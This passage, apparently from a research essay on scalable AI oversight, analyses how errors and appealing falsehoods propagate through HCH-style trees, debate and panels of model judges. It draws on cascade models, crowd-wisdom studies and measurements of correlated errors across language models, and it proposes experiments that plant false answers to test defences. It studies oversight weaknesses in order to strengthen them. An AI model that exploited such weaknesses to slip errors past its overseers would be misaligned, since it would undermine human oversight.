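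The background knowledge Wentworth discusses can therefore help a tree choose which claims to test, so that it needs fewer experiments to find the true ones. But if H's background knowledge makes a false claim look too obvious to test, the tree won't run the experiment that could correct it.

### Tests during training

An outside check could also keep errors from accumulating over rounds of iterated amplification. In mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the model trained on the correct answers became more accurate than the one rewarded only by a weak judge, which suggests that such a check is useful. But people want an oversight tree for questions that, unlike these mathematics problems, have no known answers.

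A weak test may not help at all, as in the earlier example of copies passing on reports about trams. Each copy starts by giving a two-thirds chance that trams usually lose money, then reads a report that is right 60% of the time. Suppose that trams usually pay for themselves, and that each copy also runs one new test, which is right 70% of the time. A copy that reads a false report and gets a correct test result still puts the chance that trams lose money at 56%, so it repeats the error. If the test is right 80% of the time, the figure falls to 43% and the copy corrects the report. In this example, a test must be right more than 75% of the time to outweigh the report and H's starting assumption together.

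Even with the better test, the last copy is right only 80% of the time, however many copies ran tests before it, because each copy passes on its conclusion but not the test result behind it. If the copies passed on their results instead, a reader with results from eleven of the weaker tests would be right 92% of the time. So a tree needs to keep a record of its experiments that the root's helpers can consult, or most of the experimental evidence will be lost in the summaries.

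### Questions that no experiment can answer

Experiments can't settle some parts of the transit question. Whether the city should spend money now to save its residents time later is partly a question of value. An experiment can show what residents prefer, but not whether the city ought to follow their preferences when the people who will use the line aren't born yet. The cost of running the trams over thirty years is a question of fact, but the city has to decide before anyone can measure it. If the root is asking whether a powerful AI system will stay safe once people depend on it, a failed test might itself be the disaster the test was meant to rule out.

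Other checks can partly substitute for experiment. For distant consequences, the tree could first forecast the costs of lines that other cities built decades ago, with the outcomes hidden from every node. That would turn some of Wentworth's background knowledge into a real test, provided H doesn't remember the outcomes. Nodes could also commit to predictions for the next year, though early signs can mislead, and a tree that learned to predict them might be no better at predicting results thirty years away. For questions of value, the designers could ask the same question in two equivalent ways. Different answers would show that the judgement depends on the wording, but matching answers would prove much less, since nodes could endorse a popular slogan however it was worded.

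The copies could also experiment on themselves, as Wentworth suggested. The designers could plant a false but appealing argument about values, such as one with a hidden contradiction, in one branch and see whether it reaches the root. This would measure how well the tree resists flaws the designers know how to write, but it would not directly check for a mistaken value that the designers share with H.

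### Whether tested answers protect the rest

Experiments can cover only some of the subquestions, so the laboratory's value depends a great deal on whether it also improves the answers that nobody tests. A test result might count against an untested claim that implies a different result. For example, if the claim that trams ruin cities implies that few people will ride the trial bus, a full bus counts against the claim. Nodes might also learn from failed predictions which kinds of argument to distrust in untested answers. But testing could also make untested answers less reliable, because a parent who sees that three parts of an answer passed their tests may extend the same trust to a fourth part that had none. Appealing falsehoods would then spread most easily among claims that can't be tested.

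The tree experiment with planted false answers could distinguish between these. The experimenters would know the correct answer to every subquestion but let the nodes test only half of them. One group of trees would have no tests. A second would predict the result of each test and then see it. A third would receive the same results as facts, without predicting them first, to show how much of any benefit comes from knowing more. Some of the planted falsehoods on untestable subquestions would conflict with a test result, and others would be unrelated to any of them.

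The main measure is how often an appealing false answer beats a true one on subquestions that nobody can test. If that happens 60% of the time without a laboratory and less than 50% of the time with one, testing some answers is enough to stop falsehoods from spreading among the others. About 400 contests in each group would usually be enough to detect that difference. If only falsehoods that conflict with a test result won less often, the protection would depend on logical connections to tested answers, and it would probably not extend to questions of value. If unconnected falsehoods also won less often, and the drop was larger in the group that made predictions, nodes would have learned something general about which arguments to trust. If the rate with a laboratory rose above 60%, the tested answers would be making untested ones seem more credible, and the designers would need to keep tested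 and untested answers separate in everything a parent reads.

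## Whether the choice of people prevents shared errors

A laboratory can't help correct a false claim that H never thinks to test, but a different person might have questioned it. The participant who asked Wentworth about laboratories also let him assume he could pick the people.

Wentworth picked copies of himself. His first thought was that they would politely mutiny and refuse to run a bureaucracy, but that if left to themselves they might form small teams, talk on a forum and offer bounties for solving problems. He didn't think memetic selection would cripple them, because it is "exactly the sort of thing they'd be on the lookout for", but he wasn't confident of this, and he was much more pessimistic about the vast majority of other people. He also distrusted his intuition, because he supposed that most people expect a society of their own copies to work better than existing ones, and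 that most of them are probably wrong.

The participant then pointed out that H needn't be one person. It could be a team, such as Wentworth, Christiano, Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky (an early writer on the dangers of AI). H could also change from level to level. Wentworth agreed, and said at some point this amounts to simulating the whole alignment community. Neither worked out how much a team would help.

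### Votes and independence

The usual mathematical argument for a varied team is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) states it, if each judge is right more than half the time and they err independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of judges grows. Eleven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time give a correct majority about 75% of the time, while eleven identical copies of one such judge stay at 60% because they all vote the same way. If the independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 25% of the time.

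If a false meme convinces most people who read it, each judge is right less than half the time on that question, like the judges who are right 40% of the time. Adding more judges then makes a wrong verdict more likely, even if they have never met.

A good overall score can hide this. Suppose that 80% of questions are ordinary and each judge gets 70% of them right, while the other 20% involve a catchy falsehood and each judge gets only 20% of those right. Overall, each judge is then right 60% of the time and a majority of eleven about 74%. A designer who looked only at the total would think the vote was working, even though it lowered accuracy on the questions with a catchy falsehood from 20% to about 1%.

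A varied team helps if its members fall for different falsehoods. Suppose each of five people would accept a tenth of all catchy falsehoods. A majority would accept fewer than one in a hundred if their weaknesses were independent, but a full tenth if their weaknesses were identical.

Changing H from level to level has a similar effect. Suppose each person finds half of all false warnings convincing, and a warning must convince ten readers to reach the root. Half of the false warnings get there if the readers are copies of one person, but only about one in a thousand does if they are ten people with unrelated judgments. But if one false warning in twenty convinces nearly everyone, those still reach the root and make up almost everything false that it reads. Steiner's strongest attractors would be among them, because they draw on ordinary human nature, which even a varied team shares.

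Experts can share a mistake too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, without good evidence. A hand-picked team of the best physicists of 1880 would probably have believed in the aether.

### When helpers read each other's conclusions

People with different weaknesses can still lose their independence by reading each other's answers. In an information cascade, people sensibly follow those who answered before them, so their own evidence never reaches anyone else.

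Suppose helpers investigate one after another whether trams usually lose money. Each runs a test that is right two-thirds of the time and reads the earlier conclusions, but not the test results behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a helper goes with its own test. The first two helpers therefore report what their own tests found. If they agree, their two reports outweigh the third helper's single test, so the third repeats their conclusion whatever that test shows, and so does everyone after that. If they disagree, their reports cancel out and the next two helpers are in the same position as the first two.

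Both tests in a pair are right four times in nine, and both are wrong one time in nine, so the line settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time, however many helpers join it. If the helpers hadn't read each other's reports, a vote among eleven would be wrong only 12% of the time, and a vote among 101 almost never. *A normative theory of luck* describes a similar process in popular choices, where people set aside their own beliefs because they assume that others know more.

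The basic tree mostly prevents cascades, because the helpers of one parent can't see each other's answers. Strong HCH allows them, since a helper can hold a reference to another helper who is working on the same question. A parent can also start one by asking its helpers one at a time and telling each what the previous one said. In iterated amplification, each new model has already learned the previous model's conclusions. The same mistake helps the urgent warning spread when a node sees that a copy of itself forwarded the warning and counts that as a second opinion. Designers could require helpers to record an answer before reading anyone else's, and to send their test results along with their conclusions.

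### What seeing other estimates does to a crowd

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and paid them for close answers. The students sat in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing.

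When students saw other estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group as a whole didn't become significantly more accurate. The truth ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, so the range became a worse guide for an outsider. The students also became more confident.

An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use explains how people can learn from each other while the group learns nothing:

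group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates.

If the truth is 100 and two people say 80 and 140, their average of 110 has a squared error of 100, which is the average of their individual squared errors (1,000) minus the variance of their answers (900). If both say 110 instead, each is closer to the truth, but their average is the same. A parent will find the same figure from ten helpers more convincing than ten scattered figures, even if the helpers agree only because they read each other's answers.

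In an online experiment, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017, *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*) had people estimate quantities such as the calories in food (Northwestern University, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*). When everyone had the same number of connections, seeing others' estimates made the group more accurate. The average can improve in this way if people with poor first estimates revise them more than people with good ones. When a few people had far more connections than the rest, the result depended on whether those few were accurate (Becker, 2018, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*).

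Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls this centralisation the key property of a network for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the shape of the network isn't enough to predict the outcome, because its effect depends on what people believed at the start. This second finding seems more useful for HCH. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how influence can tighten a crowd's agreement around the wrong value if most people start out wrong in the same direction. A tree of copies starts with one person's first impression at every node, so it has the drawback of a centralised network even if no node has more connections than another.

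Communication can also end a search too early. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist uses the treatment that looks better so far and tells colleagues the results. If the new treatment does badly by chance in its first trials and everyone hears about it, everyone drops it, and no further results can correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only a few colleagues, some may keep using the new treatment long enough for the results to show that it is better. In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer links found the better treatment more often, though more slowly. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this advantage is limited to hard problems, such as when the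 two treatments are almost equally good. An oversight tree would face many hard problems, so it seems worth keeping some branches out of contact until late in the process.

### Variety against ability

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a theorem that people often cite in favour of mixed teams. Each member of a team improves an answer until they get stuck, then hands it to the next. The theorem assumes that nobody can always reach the best answer alone, but that somebody in the population can improve any answer that falls short of it. Under these and some other assumptions, a large enough team picked at random from a very large population beats a team of the best individuals. The best individuals lose because, in a population that large, they are all copies of the same problem solver and get stuck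 in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has almost no content. Its assumptions guarantee that the random team can get past every sticking point and that the team of the best cannot, so the conclusion follows trivially and is little evidence about real groups. This is a fair criticism of using the theorem to decide whom a company should hire, but it has less force against applying it to HCH, because HCH really is a team of copies.

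When the theorem is applied to memes, the more troublesome assumption is that everyone recognises a better answer when they see one. In the transit question, a mixed team may well include someone who thinks of testing the soil, but the others may still prefer the story about the bankrupt town.

### Different models, similar mistakes

The nodes in today's agent trees are models rather than people, and a designer could mix models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much variety this provides. On one set of multiple-choice questions given to 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. A model acting as a judge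 also overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

A standard formula converts N judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The effective number of independent judges, N_eff, never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors, however many judges are added. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges, and a thousand judges like them would count as fewer than two. N_eff measures information but does not predict how accurate a vote will be. On one dataset, the three judges averaged 92% accuracy and their majority vote was right 93.3% of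 the time. On a safety dataset, they averaged 71% and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

Adding weaker models made the errors less correlated. A panel of eleven strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges on the first dataset and 3.1 on the second. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on the first dataset, slightly less often than the three strong models, and 71.3% of the time on the second, slightly more often than they were. So adding variety helps little when the added judges are much worse.

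Errors were also widely shared in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This resembles a root who has a helper with the right answer but can't tell which helper that is.

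Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about twice the rate that their pairwise correlations implied. Voting, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, fails on these problems too. The figure rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail.

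Asking one model repeatedly doesn't prevent shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated the noise in rough numerical estimates from each model's typical error on a question. The noise was independent between attempts, so averaging removed it. The typical errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.65, and averaging left much of that error in place. *Model Capability Dominates* also found that giving copies of one model different strategies, such as trying small cases or working backwards, didn't fix shared errors.

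A mixed team of people may share fewer errors than a mixed team of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, three people would be equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters, compared with 1.2 for the three models.

### Letting an opponent overrule the humans

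Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, has proposed a way to live with errors that all the people share. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), he assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim, Bob argues against it, and humans answer the basic questions that come up. Bob may choose a rule R that marks some of these questions, where R(x) = 1 means that he can replace the human answer to question x with any answer he likes. The rule must satisfy

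Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε,

for questions x drawn from some agreed distribution. If both debaters are perfect players, Alice wins only if her argument survives any such set of replacements. Her conclusion then holds whichever answers the humans got wrong, so long as they got no more than that share wrong.

Suppose Alice's case against design A depends on people's belief that trams ruin towns. Bob can win by replacing that one answer. If she has several separate reasons, any of which would be enough, he may not be able to replace them all. Having several reasons helps against memes because the designers don't have to know which of their own beliefs are memes.

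Bob can't write out his rule for every possible question. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking him about each question separately, with his memory reset each time. The designers can then use a sample of questions to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving wasn't sure how to avoid that.

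Choosing the distribution is a harder problem. If it consists of questions people normally answer, trained debaters might steer towards strange questions on which people are nearly always wrong. Using the questions that trained debaters actually raise instead makes it harder to defend the assumption that people are rarely wrong. A commenter raised a related problem for Alice. Questions about trams are a tiny fraction of what people normally answer, so Bob might be able to replace every answer about them and defeat a true claim.

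The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply was to compare ordinary answers with those of larger expert teams who have more time, but this misses errors that the experts also make. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. That makes the system about as cautious as it can be while still making progress, which may not be cautious enough.

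In a comment, Irving warned that systematic human bias could make the whole tree of questions unsafe before anyone uses debate to search it. His example was that people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. A team of alignment researchers might share that bias.

### Copies or a mixed team

Using a mix of people loses some of the shared aims and low-effort protocols that Dai and Shah saw as advantages of using copies. A helper who prefers buses may bias an estimate against trams, and an engineer and an economist will have to explain more to each other than two engineers would.

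A team copied at every node keeps most of these advantages. Each node contains the same four people, who could practise a protocol together before anyone copies them. They can also catch each other's mistakes, particularly if they write down their views before discussing them. But whatever fools the team as a whole fools it at every node. Using a different team at each level reduces that risk, but a ten-level tree would then need ten rounds of teaching. It would be reasonable to copy one team for most of the work and bring in different people as critics. The debate panels that mixed five language models give this some support, because a lone judge with the right answer gave way less often on those panels.

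The tree experiment with planted false answers could test whether the choice of people prevents shared errors if researchers first tried each falsehood on people outside the tree. Some falsehoods would fool most people in every profession, and others would fool mainly people in one, such as engineers. The researchers would then compare trees staffed by a single profession, trees with the same mix of professions at every node, and trees with a different profession at each level. Everyone would learn the same protocol, and the groups would have to be equally accurate on ordinary questions, or a difference in skill could be mistaken for an effect of variety. Repeating the mixed trees without the protocol would show how much their results depend on it.

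If mixing professions helps only through voting, it should remove most falsehoods that fool one profession and leave those that fool every profession about as common as before. If the universal falsehoods also became rarer near the root of the tree, members of a mixed team would be improving each other's reasoning as well as outvoting each other's mistakes. The researchers should also record the number of true answers lost, the time spent on explanations, and the number of questions on which every kind of tree failed. For a version with AI helpers, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests using research problems whose solutions appeared after the models' training ended, so that the researchers have answers that weren't in the training data.
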